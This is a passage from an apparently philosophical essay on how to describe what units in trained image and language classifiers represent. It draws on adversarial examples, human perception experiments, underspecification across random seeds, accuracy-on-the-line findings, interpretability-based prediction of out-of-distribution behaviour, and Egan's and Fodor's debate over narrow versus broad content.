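Whether the altered cat contains real signs of dogs matters to Fodor's and Neander's verdicts. The debate over the work of Ilyas and colleagues tended to treat the fragile patterns as either real features of the data or noise. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), Buckner argued that some may instead be artefacts, which are systematic, repeatable patterns that an instrument creates in interacting with the world. A lens flare, for example, indicates a bright light and isn't random, even though it is not part of the scene.

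Artefacts mislead people who don't know what causes them. Someone who had never heard of the Doppler effect might conclude that a train's horn itself changes pitch as the train passes. Meteorologists, who understand the effect, use it to measure how fast weather is approaching. Buckner's closest parallel to a neural network is the Gibbs phenomenon. If you build a signal with a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots at the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot shows where the jump is but distorts the signal's height, so it could help someone time a heartbeat but cause a serious mistake if someone used the voltage to set a pacemaker.

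The fragile patterns might also be real but accessible only to unfamiliar kinds of perception. Many animals have four types of colour receptor and see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people can't. Buckner connects this with a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green", and the puzzle is why scientists rely only on green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped people to notice properties worth relying on. Buckner says this gives people a reason to trust the patterns they notice but doesn't show that patterns they can't notice are useless.

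Buckner suggests three ways to make progress:

- Classify the fragile patterns and find out which designs and settings produce each kind. Researchers did this for the chequerboard patterns in computer-generated images, traced them to one step in the network and largely removed them. Goh's mixtures of a useful feature with a useless one are candidates for discarding, since a better feature can always replace them.
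- Apply many different methods to the same data, as sociologists do when they trust no single survey. A pattern that turns up independently in all of them is less likely to be an artefact.
- Judge explanations by several standards, such as precision and fit with other theories, as well as by whether people find them intuitive. A pattern that nobody can grasp may still earn its place.

Comparing methods has given mixed results so far. Fragile patterns that networks of different designs share are unlikely to be artefacts of one design, but Li and colleagues' results on transfer leave open the possibility that some are artefacts of training with labels.

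If the dog unit responds to an artefact, "dog" and "noise" are both poor descriptions of what excites it. An artefact could accompany most dog photographs and still appear without a dog, just as a lens flare can come from a street lamp instead of the sun. To describe the artefact properly, researchers would have to mention both the pictures and the processing.

### Do the same pictures fool people?

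Elsayed and colleagues concluded that these alterations also influence people's choices. Complete immunity would have suggested a deep difference between how people and networks respond to dogs. The researchers tested 38 people with pictures altered to fool ten networks at once. They first passed the pictures through a blur that imitates the eye, so that the attack couldn't depend on detail people can't see. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255 of its range, which is enough to notice. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns to interrupt further processing, and the person chose between two names, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned the same alteration upside down before adding it to the picture.

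Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report a similar experiment, also with 38 people, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. The altered pictures raised the error rate by between 4 and 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down control. They point out that such large alterations might simply hide important parts of the animal. People given unlimited time to tell cats from dogs still made more errors on the altered pictures, 13.5 per cent against 8.9.

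Their later experiments avoid this problem. About 390 people took part in each, with no time limit and alterations of only 2/255 to 16/255. In one, people saw two copies of the same photograph, say of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and had to say which looked more like a cat. The alterations had a very small but real effect on people, who picked the copy altered towards the class in question about 6 percentage points more often than chance. With the smallest alteration they did so 52 per cent of the time, against 85.3 per cent for a network that had not been used to make the pictures.

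In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 1,800 people pictures that had fooled networks and, in most of their eight experiments, asked them to guess the machine's answer. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns or static, not photographs with invisible changes. Zhou and Firestone reported that 98 per cent of people beat chance when choosing between the machine's label and a random one, and 88 per cent did when choosing from 48 labels.

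Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that counting people who beat chance exaggerates the agreement. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone who matched the machine on two pictures counted as agreeing with it, and by this measure even blindfolded people would show 45 per cent agreement. They instead calculated the average share of pictures on which people and the machine agreed.

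| Task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| One of 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight pictures of static | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs altered in one corner | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered three-dimensional objects | 59.6% | 50% |

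In new experiments, people saw ten of the abstract pictures, each with the network's label and three others. They chose the network's label 49.8 per cent of the time when the other labels were picked at random. When the other labels shared an obvious feature with the picture, such as an orange curve, that fell to 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected by chance. The network was more than 99 per cent confident in its label even though all those alternatives were available to it. People seem to have used a few simple cues to rule out implausible answers.

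Zhou and Firestone have an explanation that survives this criticism. A cloud can look *like* a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. People can express that difference, but a classifier has to choose a name from its list. When it labels a strange picture "dog", the label may mean only "more like a dog than anything else on the list", which would be a smaller mistake than it appears. This explanation fits the abstract patterns better than the altered cat, because the list includes a better name for the cat. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that people could see a gibbon in the famous altered panda.

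### Recovering from a mistake

A person who mistakes a distant fox for a dog can still think about dogs. Similarly, errors such as firing at altered cats don't by themselves show that a dog unit fails to represent dogs.

But some reasons for crediting people with the concept of a dog don't apply to most classifiers. Fodor remarked that a frog will go on snapping at pellets forever, while a person who swats at a speck can find out that it wasn't a fly. Buckner turned this into a theory in 2022. Roughly, a state represents whatever property it would come to indicate better if, in its present surroundings, further learning from its own errors changed it at all. His three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a "big kitty". He argues that her concept already meant "cat", because she was on course to stop applying it to tigers.

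The theory applies only to learners that can detect their own mistakes. An animal that mistakes a decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers. When it finds neither, it has evidence that something was wrong, without being told the answer. The frog can't learn from its mistakes about pellets, so its cells have no content of this kind, though they may have a simpler kind.

Like the frog, a classifier with fixed weights doesn't learn from repetition. It will give the same altered cat the same high dog score however often someone presents it. Its weights do change in response to errors during training, but the labels supply the corrections. Buckner sets such networks aside because his theory is meant to explain correction without relying on a person who supplies the answers. He is more interested in networks that learn by predicting their own inputs, such as the next moment of a stream of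 sensations.

Even a network of that kind might not end up representing camels. William James observed that people can't tell two things apart if they have never experienced them separately. He asked whether anyone would distinguish cold from wet if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold. A network trained only on camels on sand would have no prediction errors that led it to represent the animal separately from the background, and its state might mean something like "camel on sand". Adding a few camels on grass to the training data could lead it to separate the two.

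Buckner's theory suggests a way to find out, modelled on an experiment he helped run with ravens. The birds had learned to spy through a peephole on a person hiding food. Later, when they hid their own food near an open peephole, they guarded it as if a rival were watching, although they could see no other bird. They had connected a new cue, the open peephole, with being seen. A similar test for a network would be to continue training it, without labels, on pictures of camels in unfamiliar places, and check whether the unit comes to respond to the camel or to the sand.

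## Which descriptions predict behaviour outside the training distribution?

A description of a network can be good for predicting one aspect of its behaviour and useless for predicting another. Someone who plans to use a dog classifier on beach photographs, where nobody has tested it, may want to predict its answer for a particular photograph, the kinds of mistake it will make, or the share of photographs it will get right.

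Running the network on a photograph shows exactly how it classifies that photograph, but doesn't give a general rule such as "it misses dogs on sand". To estimate accuracy on beach photographs this way, someone also has to collect and label them. Shorter descriptions of the network are useful if they save some of this work.

### Same training, same score, different behaviour

A description of a network that gives only its task, training data and test score may not predict how well it classifies corrupted pictures. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage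 points. On heavily pixelated pictures, it averaged 19.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The networks that did slightly better on ordinary pictures were not reliably better on the corrupted ones.

The 50 networks also disagreed more about individual pictures from ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Two of them gave different answers 51 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Networks that make more mistakes have more ways to differ, which explains part of the increase.

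D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different networks that do about equally well on new data from the training source. The seed then helps to decide which of several equally good rules a network learns. In the cow and grass example, by contrast, the background is the better clue, so training should push every network towards it, and someone who knows the data can predict the failure.

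Ten networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease differed only in some of their starting weights. Two of them gave nearly equally reliable probabilities on images from the four types of camera used in training, but one was clearly more reliable than the other on images from a fifth type.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 runs began with the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

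The researchers then used sentence pairs designed to detect a shortcut, the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. By this rule, "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". The first row of the table gives accuracy on ordinary test pairs, which have three possible answers. The other rows give accuracy on pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer and guessing would be right half the time.

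| Sentence pairs | Worst run | Average | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| With a relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| With a conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On the ordinary test, two runs gave the same answer 93.1 per cent of the time on average. Nobody could have predicted from those results that one run would get every swapped pair wrong and another would get two-thirds of them right. Knowing the shortcut still helps to predict the *kind* of error. Nearly every run got nearly every passive pair wrong in the way the shortcut predicts. For the other pairs, the shortcut predicts what a wrong answer will be but not how often a particular run will give it.

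### Twin Earth in reverse

McCoy's 100 networks have different intrinsic functions, unlike Putnam's twins, who are identical inside and differ only in their surroundings. The networks share their task, labels and training data, and their test scores are almost the same. To predict which of them will fail on swapped sentences, a description must therefore include something that varies between the networks.

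That fact could be about the model's training history, because the seed and the order of the examples also vary. Together with the rest of the training procedure, they determine the final weights if the computer does its arithmetic the same way each time. But the only known way to find out from a seed how the model will handle swapped sentences is to train it and test the result.

The full intrinsic function has the opposite drawback, because it separates all 100 networks, including pairs that behave alike in practice. A coarser internal difference may be more useful. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that grouped the same 100 networks by the "basin" their weights lie in, a region where the loss stays low. The two resulting groups were essentially the same as those obtained by separating networks that had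 learned to use grammar from those that relied on shared words.

### Predicting accuracy from accuracy

When networks differ widely in test score, the score predicts a great deal. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and compared their accuracy on the training source with their accuracy on a shifted one. For many pairs of sources, the models fell close to a line:

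Φ⁻¹(accuracy on the new source) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on the training source) + b.

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 95 per cent becomes about 1.64. The slope a and the constant b depend on the two sources. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, for example, a model with 85 per cent accuracy on the training source should get about 70 per cent on the new one, and a model with 95 per cent should get about 87 per cent.

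The fit was often very close. The line accounted for 99.5 per cent of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.1, whose makers closely followed the original dataset's collection process. It accounted for 98.4 per cent among 162 models that classified satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of data mostly moved it along the line.

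This is consistent with the results for the 50 copies of ResNet-50. Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from poor to excellent, while the 50 copies sit at almost the same point on the line. A line can predict well that a strong network will beat a weak one, but be almost no help in comparing two networks with the same score. How much this matters depends on the shift. On ObjectNet, the standard deviation among the 50 copies was only 0.2 points, so one estimate for all of them would have been good enough.

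Fitting the line to accuracy requires labelled pictures from the new source. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek and colleagues (2022) estimated the line for neural networks without those labels. They measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer on each source. When accuracy followed a line, agreement usually followed one with nearly the same slope and intercept. Researchers can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on the new source from its known accuracy on the original one.

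A simpler method uses the agreement rate itself as the estimate. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, its rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.926 on drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and 0.979 on microscope images of cells. (A rank correlation of 1 means that the method puts the models in exactly the right order.)

### Where the line breaks down

Miller and colleagues reported exceptions to their own finding. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95 per cent accuracy at the hospitals they were trained on scored between about 50 per cent (no better than guessing) and 95 per cent at a new one.

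A close linear relationship between networks' accuracy on the training source and on a new source can also hide failures, because accuracy is an average over all the pictures. Suppose network A gets 80 per cent on the training source and network B gets 90 per cent because it relies more on the background. The new source has 800 pictures with the usual backgrounds, on which A and B again get 80 and 90 per cent, and 200 with unusual backgrounds, on which A gets 60 per cent and B gets 40. Overall, A gets 76 per cent and B gets 80, so B scores higher on both sources although it is much worse on pictures with unusual backgrounds.

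Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that a strong overall correlation between accuracy on old and new data can hide a negative correlation on a large subset of the new data. They trained 1,800 networks to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested them on X-rays from a new hospital system. The overall correlation across the networks was 0.86. On a chosen subset of 55,000 X-rays, about 77 per cent of the new collection, it was −0.60, so networks that did better on the training source tended to do worse on this subset. For wildlife photographs from a new camera location, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of about 1,000 pictures.

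The researchers had searched for subsets with a negative correlation, so the result needed checking. They chose the pictures using one group of networks and measured the correlation on another, and it stayed negative even when the two groups had different designs. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most difficult pictures had a correlation near zero, so hard or badly labelled pictures don't fully explain the effect. The researchers didn't test whether the effect carries over to new pictures, and its size varied. In a collection where the new source was sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6 per cent of the pictures.

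The linear relationship between accuracy inside and outside the training distribution may have looked so general because of the benchmarks used to test it. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* works out when a shift will expose a network's reliance on a shortcut, and concludes that the relationship disappears under such shifts. Most of the popular benchmarks it examines don't include a shift of this kind.

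Training on wrong labels can also break the usual relationship, in which networks with higher accuracy on the training source have higher accuracy on a new one. In Sanyal, Hu and colleagues' *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the colours of the digits in the training pictures partly predicted the labels. When the networks fitted noisy labels completely, those with higher accuracy on the training source had lower accuracy on the new one. The usual relationship returned when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the networks had fitted the noise.

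Agreement between networks is a poor guide to their accuracy when the data contains a shortcut. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that networks in this situation agreed with each other more than their accuracy warranted, so someone who relied on their agreement would overestimate their accuracy. This would be expected if the networks had all learned the same shortcut. For example, two networks that both use grass to recognise cows will agree about a cow on sand and both be wrong.

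### Predicting the kind of error

Predicting what a network will get wrong requires a description of what it responds to, which accuracy figures don't provide. A distal description is often the most useful. For example, "uses shared words" predicted the direction of BERT's mistakes, and "uses grass" predicts which cows a classifier will miss.

*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a number for each feature's strength. It reports that when two features always occur together in training and later separate, classifiers usually follow the stronger one. The number depends on the method of classification, so a claim such as "grass is a strong feature" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of classifier.

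People's mistakes are also a partial guide to the mistakes networks make outside the training distribution. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared wrong answers from people and networks on increasingly distorted pictures. With moderate distortion, several networks' mistakes resembled people's nearly as much as one person's mistakes resembled another's. The gap between these two levels of resemblance was largest for pictures that had lost their fine detail. When this loss was severe, people also often outperformed the networks.

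Unusual inputs can also show which of two explanations is right. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation system that makes mistakes about gender. The system might use a person's profession as a proxy for gender, or it might represent gender directly. Both explanations fit the ordinary data, so we can tell them apart only by testing their predictions on other data.

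### Looking inside the network

If networks with the same test score differ internally, internal measurements might predict how their behaviour will differ on new inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this with 270 small transformers that judged strings of parentheses. In training, every string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, like "())". A network could therefore get every answer right by checking the nesting or by counting. The new test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers but wrong nesting, so the counting rule accepts them and the nesting rule rejects them.

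All 270 networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary strings. On the test strings, 66 followed the counting rule perfectly, about a tenth came close to the nesting rule, and most of the others were in between. Eighteen unexpectedly accepted a string if its first symbol was an opening parenthesis. They can't have been using this rule on ordinary strings, because it gets half of the bad ones wrong.

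A transformer contains attention heads, which give each position in the input a weight. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose weights, on ordinary strings, distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the test strings. Only 68 per cent of the networks that mostly followed the rule had such a head.

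They also compared this sign with the networks' settings, such as the number of layers. Each score in the table is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Evidence | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Head that tracks nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
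| Simple statistics of all heads | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Coarse facts about a network's design and training predicted its behaviour better than the internal signs did in familiar settings, but were almost useless in unfamiliar ones, where the internal signs still helped. A second experiment used 79 networks that turned English statements into questions. All had the same design and training settings and, like McCoy's, differed essentially only in their seeds, so those settings could not predict differences in their behaviour. A similar kind of head scored 0.76.

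A head can predict a behaviour without causing it. When the researchers made every head spread its attention evenly, networks with one type of nesting head got worse at following the nesting rule, but networks with another type got better, so the second type had predicted rule-following while interfering with it. The same change lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, so testing only on ordinary strings would have made the heads seem unimportant.

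These tasks are artificial, with two known rules and dozens or hundreds of trained networks to compare. Someone with a single large classifier has neither the known rules nor the other networks. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) goes further and argues that a network generalises outside its training data only if its internal representation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. People can apply this standard to parentheses because they can write down the rule, but nobody can write one down for photographs of dogs. The results on accuracy also suggest that an approximation is often good enough to be useful on data from a new source.

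Other studies used more realistic models:

- **Language models.** Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether a model's answer to a given question would be correct. On unfamiliar inputs, internal variables that helped to cause the answer were better predictors than ones chosen without regard to causes. This looks different from the result for parentheses, but the task was different too, since they predicted single answers and not which rule a network had learned.
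- **Arithmetic.** *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found that models did better on a new format when it engaged the same internal units as a familiar one. But the model's uncertainty about its answer, which is much easier to measure, predicted correctness as well or better.
- **Transfer to new classes.** Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, measured the shape of the cloud of activations that each class produces. They compared two sets of weights for each of 20 ImageNet designs. When the older set had clouds that spread in more useful directions, it transferred better to new classes, even though the newer set had higher ImageNet accuracy. This test involves training a new last layer, so it shows how useful the hidden layers are and not whether the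 existing dog unit will work elsewhere.

The strongest result for image classifiers comes from Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*. For each class, they extracted a circuit, the small part of the network that does most of the work for that class, and compared circuits across styles such as photographs and cartoons. Their score is

average similarity of same-class circuits − average similarity of different-class circuits.

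The score is high if a network uses much the same circuit to recognise dogs in every style and doesn't use nearly the same circuit for horses. Across 48 classifiers, the score's rank correlation with accuracy on an unseen style was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the best of three standard methods for comparing activations.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that the score will eventually rank classifiers correctly, assuming that more accurate classifiers have higher average scores. They checked that assumption by experiment but didn't derive it. The result also depends on which styles someone compares, because each circuit is defined for a particular style, although they present the score as needing only the weights.

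### Comparing the descriptions

| Description | What it predicts | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network, run on the input | The exact output | The weights and the input | Gives no general rule |
| Distal label, such as "dog unit" | Typical outputs on familiar pictures | Almost nothing | Altered pictures, unusual settings |
| Label that includes shortcuts, such as "cow shape and grass" | The kind of error | Experiments that separate the clues | How often a particular network errs |
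| Accuracy on the training source | Accuracy on a new source | Labelled pictures from both sources, many models | Broken shortcuts, networks with equal scores |
| Agreement between networks | Accuracy on a new source | Unlabelled pictures, several networks | Shortcuts that the networks share |
| Internal signs, such as heads or circuits | Which rule a network follows, or which network will do better | Access to the insides, many comparable networks | Little tested on large models |

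These descriptions don't divide neatly into narrow and broad ones. An exact copy of one of the parenthesis networks would have the same heads and follow the same rule, whatever its history. But the researchers learned that such a head is a sign of nesting by studying other networks with similar training. So someone who found the copy without knowing its origin would have much less reason to trust that sign.

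## Do these cases favour describing network states by their intrinsic function alone?

An individualist could argue from the altered cat and the cow on sand like this:

1. A distal label such as "dog unit" leads to wrong predictions for altered pictures and for many pictures from new sources.
2. The unit's intrinsic function gives the right value for every one of these pictures.
3. Exact duplicates of a network share that function, wherever they are and however they came about.
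4. To explain what networks do outside the training distribution, people should classify network states by whatever predicts this behaviour correctly.
5. They should therefore classify the states by intrinsic function alone.

The claims about the function are true by definition. The claim about labels is also true, although the label "dog unit" still lets us predict the unit's response to most photographs of dogs accurately. The fourth step and the word "alone" in the conclusion both need defending.

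The argument looks strongest for faults of a single network. Nakkiran's altered pictures hardly ever fool a second network trained in the same way, so no one can predict from a description of the task and the data which pictures will work. Networks that differ only in their random seeds raise the same problem. The individualist can also point to real duplicates. Oscar's duplicate on Twin Earth is imaginary, but anyone can make an exact copy of a network by copying its file of weights. Hospitals in two countries might run the same file, and an engineer who wants one description that stays true of every copy needs a narrow one.

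### A formula that works anywhere

The argument comes from Frances Egan's philosophical work on theories that treat perception as computation. In *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, Egan (1999) takes many of her examples from David Marr's theory of vision. According to Marr, early vision includes a filter that computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian, which in effect smooths an image and measures how its brightness changes from point to point. The formula gives the filter's output for any input without reference to eyes, edges or objects.

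A device might compute depth from the small differences between the images in a creature's two eyes. In a world where light travels along bent paths, it would return the same numbers for the same pair of images, but the numbers would no longer be depths. People might be unable to say what the device represents there, if anything. They could still use its formula to predict its output, which is why Egan says that a formal description can explain and predict behaviour "in any environment".

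She also argues that narrow classifications give more general laws. In a thought experiment adapted from Martin Davies, part of one creature's visual system is physically identical to part of another creature's auditory system. Swapping the two parts would not change either creature's behaviour. A theory that calls one part "visual" and the other "auditory" leaves out the fact that they do the same calculation. Egan thinks real cases probably exist, since each sense is likely to need a smoothing filter. So, other things being equal, she says scientists should prefer the classification that includes fewer facts about a mechanism's surroundings.

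Jerry Fodor had argued for a stronger conclusion, that intrinsic duplicates must share a kind of content, called narrow content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that mental states explain behaviour by their content, and that whatever explains behaviour must belong to a thing's causal powers, which are intrinsic. A fair comparison of causal powers puts both things in the same place, so an astronaut who can lift 100 kilograms on the Moon isn't stronger than someone who can't do it on Earth. Duplicates in the same place do the same things, so Fodor concluded that their shared causal powers must include shared content. Tyler Burge replied that scientists usually identify causal powers relative to a normal environment. They would distinguish a heart from an organ for pumping waste even if a surgeon could successfully replace one with the other. Fodor later gave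 up the idea that psychology needs narrow content. Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, had already rejected his claim that all science classifies individualistically, and argued only that psychology probably will, given its goals.

Burge's example also applies to networks. The X-ray classifiers that learned to recognise where an image came from could be a bad test for COVID-19 at one hospital and a good tool for sorting files by source at another. It would be reasonable for a hospital manager to treat these as different devices and for an engineer trying to predict their scores to treat them as the same.

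### Better labels are still broad

Correcting a label after a failure usually gives another broad one, as when "cow unit" becomes a label that mentions grass as well.

An individualist can reply that the new label will also be wrong for some pictures. A green carpet might excite the unit as much as grass does. "Green, finely textured surface" would cover the carpet, but an attacker could probably still find a picture that excites the unit and shows no such surface. However often people correct the label, only the function itself accurately describes how the unit responds to every picture.

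That is true, but useful descriptions in other fields don't meet that standard either. Egan's own account of Marr suggests a more practical rule. If an inner state regularly occurs with one property of the scene in the creature's normal surroundings, Marr labels the state with that property. If it occurs with any of several properties, he lists them. For example, what he calls an edge can be a change in depth, surface orientation, lighting or reflectance. He describes a state by a feature of the image, such as a jump in brightness, only when no such label is available.

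This rule gives the same labels as before for units that respond to grass or to the brightness of an X-ray's borders. When a response depends on a fault in one network's weights, the function may be the only description available. The failures therefore call for different kinds of description, and only some favour the individualist.

### The question itself mentions the environment

Whether a pattern is useful, a rule is a shortcut or a picture is out of distribution depends on more than the network. If someone typed in weights at random and happened to duplicate a trained network, the duplicate would have no training distribution for a picture to fall outside. Even asking how a network behaves outside its training distribution therefore requires a broad description.

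Christopher Peacocke raised a similar objection to purely formal theories of the mind. Psychologists want to explain how people come to have states that are about the world, and he didn't see how a theory could do this if it left out what those states are about. Egan answers that a broad fact can have a narrow explanation, as long as the theorist adds facts about the environment.

*Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* (Egan, 1992) illustrates this with Shimon Ullman's proof that three views of four points are enough to work out the points' arrangement in space, provided that they belong to a rigid body and don't all lie in one plane. A visual system that treats moving points as parts of rigid bodies will usually be right in our world, where most things are rigid. The same mechanism would usually be wrong in a world where most things aren't rigid. To explain why it succeeds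 here, we need both a description of the mechanism and the fact that most things here are rigid.

The same is true of a classifier that uses grass to recognise cows.

Egan's reply answers Peacocke's objection but also changes the individualist's conclusion. People can classify the states by intrinsic function, but they can't explain success and failure by that function alone.

### One function in two worlds

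A small example shows how much the function leaves out. Suppose every picture has one of three patterns, *a*, *b* or *c*. A unit fires for *a* and *b* but not for *c*, and the classifier answers "dog" when the unit fires and "cat" when it doesn't. The percentages are shares of all pictures in each world.

| Pattern | Classifier's answer | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | dog | 45%, from dogs | 30%, from dogs |
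| *b* | dog | 5%, from dogs | 30%, from cats |
| *c* | cat | 50%, from cats | 40%, from cats |
| Correct answers | | 100% | 70% |

In symbols, with *f*(*x*) for the classifier's answer to pattern *x*,

accuracy = sum over all patterns *x* of P(*x*) × P(the correct label is *f*(*x*), given *x*).

This gives 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.50 = 1 for world 1 and 0.30 + 0 + 0.40 = 0.70 for world 2, because every answer to *b* is wrong in world 2. Someone who knew the function perfectly could predict that the unit would fire at *b* in both worlds, but not whether the answer "dog" would be correct. The different frequencies of the patterns in the two worlds don't lower the accuracy, since the classifier would have been right every time in world 2 if *b* had still come from dogs.

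Knowing the world isn't enough either. A second unit that fires only at *a* would be right 95 per cent of the time in world 1, where it misses the dogs with pattern *b*, and 100 per cent of the time in world 2. In world 1, people would call both units "dog units", and a test of 100 pictures would include only about five on which they differ. Yet the second unit, which scores lower in world 1, does much better than the first in world 2, and nobody could tell this from the label "dog unit".

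Now suppose an attacker in world 1 can turn *c* into *b* with a change too small to notice, and does this to every picture of a cat. The first unit's accuracy falls to 50 per cent, while the second's stays at 95 per cent. To predict this, people need to know the two functions, what the attacker can do, and that the altered pictures still count as cats.

Egan would see this as a strength of narrow classification. She compares it with the way physicists explain how a leaf falls in a windstorm. They describe the leaf and the wind separately and work out how they interact, rather than treating the leaf as a different kind of thing in each wind. If the interaction is too complicated to calculate, that is a practical difficulty, not a mistake in the method. In the example, the same *f* goes into the formula for every world, and the formula also shows what would happen in worlds nobody has visited.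 Someone who called the unit a "dog unit" in world 1 and something else in world 2 might not notice that a single device produced both results.

A network's intrinsic function, together with the world it operates in, determines its accuracy. Fodor described narrow content in much the same way, as whatever combines with an environment to determine a broad content.

This is a good reason to classify units by their function when the same network will run in several places. But it doesn't support describing them by their function alone, because calculating an accuracy also requires describing a world.

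An individualist could try to save the stronger claim by counting only the scores as behaviour and treating their correctness as a fact about the surroundings. An example in Baker's (1994) *Content and Context* makes this less attractive. Two duplicates appear on identical quiz shows in different communities. The host shows each of them a piece of nephrite, and each says "The stone is jade." The answer wins the grand prize in one community, where "jade" covers both jadeite and nephrite, but wins nothing in the other, where the word covers only jadeite. Because the contestants are duplicates, nothing inside them explains why only one of them won.

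Baker uses the case to show that broad contents pass a test Fodor designed to rule them out, but she doesn't claim that psychology has to use them. Still, people want explanations for results such as winning or losing the prize and getting a diagnosis right or wrong.

### Does the function explain anything?

A complete list of a unit's inputs and outputs would predict everything the unit does, but it might only restate the behaviour that people wanted to understand. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, give a good illustration. Wachter and colleagues had proposed explaining a computer's decision by finding the smallest change that would have reversed it. For example, the computer refused someone a loan because their income was £30,000, and would have offered it if their income had been £45,000. In symbols, the method is to

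minimise the distance between x′ and x, over all x′ to which the network gives a chosen answer different from its answer to x.

An attacker finds an adversarial example in the same way. If x is a photograph of a cat and the chosen answer is "dog", the result is an altered photograph of the cat. The matching explanation is that the network would have answered "dog" if these thousands of pixel values had been slightly different. This explanation is true and follows from the function, but it doesn't help anyone.

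Wachter and colleagues suggested two reasons why altered pictures don't explain anything. The first was that attacks usually change too many inputs, but Browne and Swift reply that the one-pixel attack changes only one and its results are just as puzzling. The second was that altered pictures aren't possible pictures of the world, but some still fool the classifier after being printed and photographed. Browne and Swift conclude that explanations differ from altered pictures in what the inputs mean to people. An applicant understands what an income is but can't connect the redness of one pixel to anything they would recognise as a reason.

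Egan has an answer for theories like Marr's. A function can be specified by a formula instead of a list, and the formula for Marr's filter fits on one line. Learning that a system computes the same function as a class of well-understood devices explains something. But nobody has such a formula for a dog unit. We have only weights, which people can't interpret by reading them.

Her argument about general laws also works less well for trained networks. Classifying units by intrinsic function gives laws that hold for every exact copy of a network in any environment. But it classifies separately trained networks, such as the 100 BERT models, as different kinds even if they behave alike. The label "dog unit" is less useful for predicting what one network will do in a new environment, but it applies to thousands of networks.

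Browne and Swift suggest looking for understandable inputs inside the network. In their invented example, the network labels a picture "building" because a hidden neuron that generally responds to hubcaps has a value of 0.32, and it would have answered "car" if the value had been 0.87. This is much closer to the loan explanation. But "hubcap" is a distal label, so the individualist has explained the output by bringing back a broad description. Philosophers have proposed several ways to keep such labels without overclaiming.

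### Labels with a stated range

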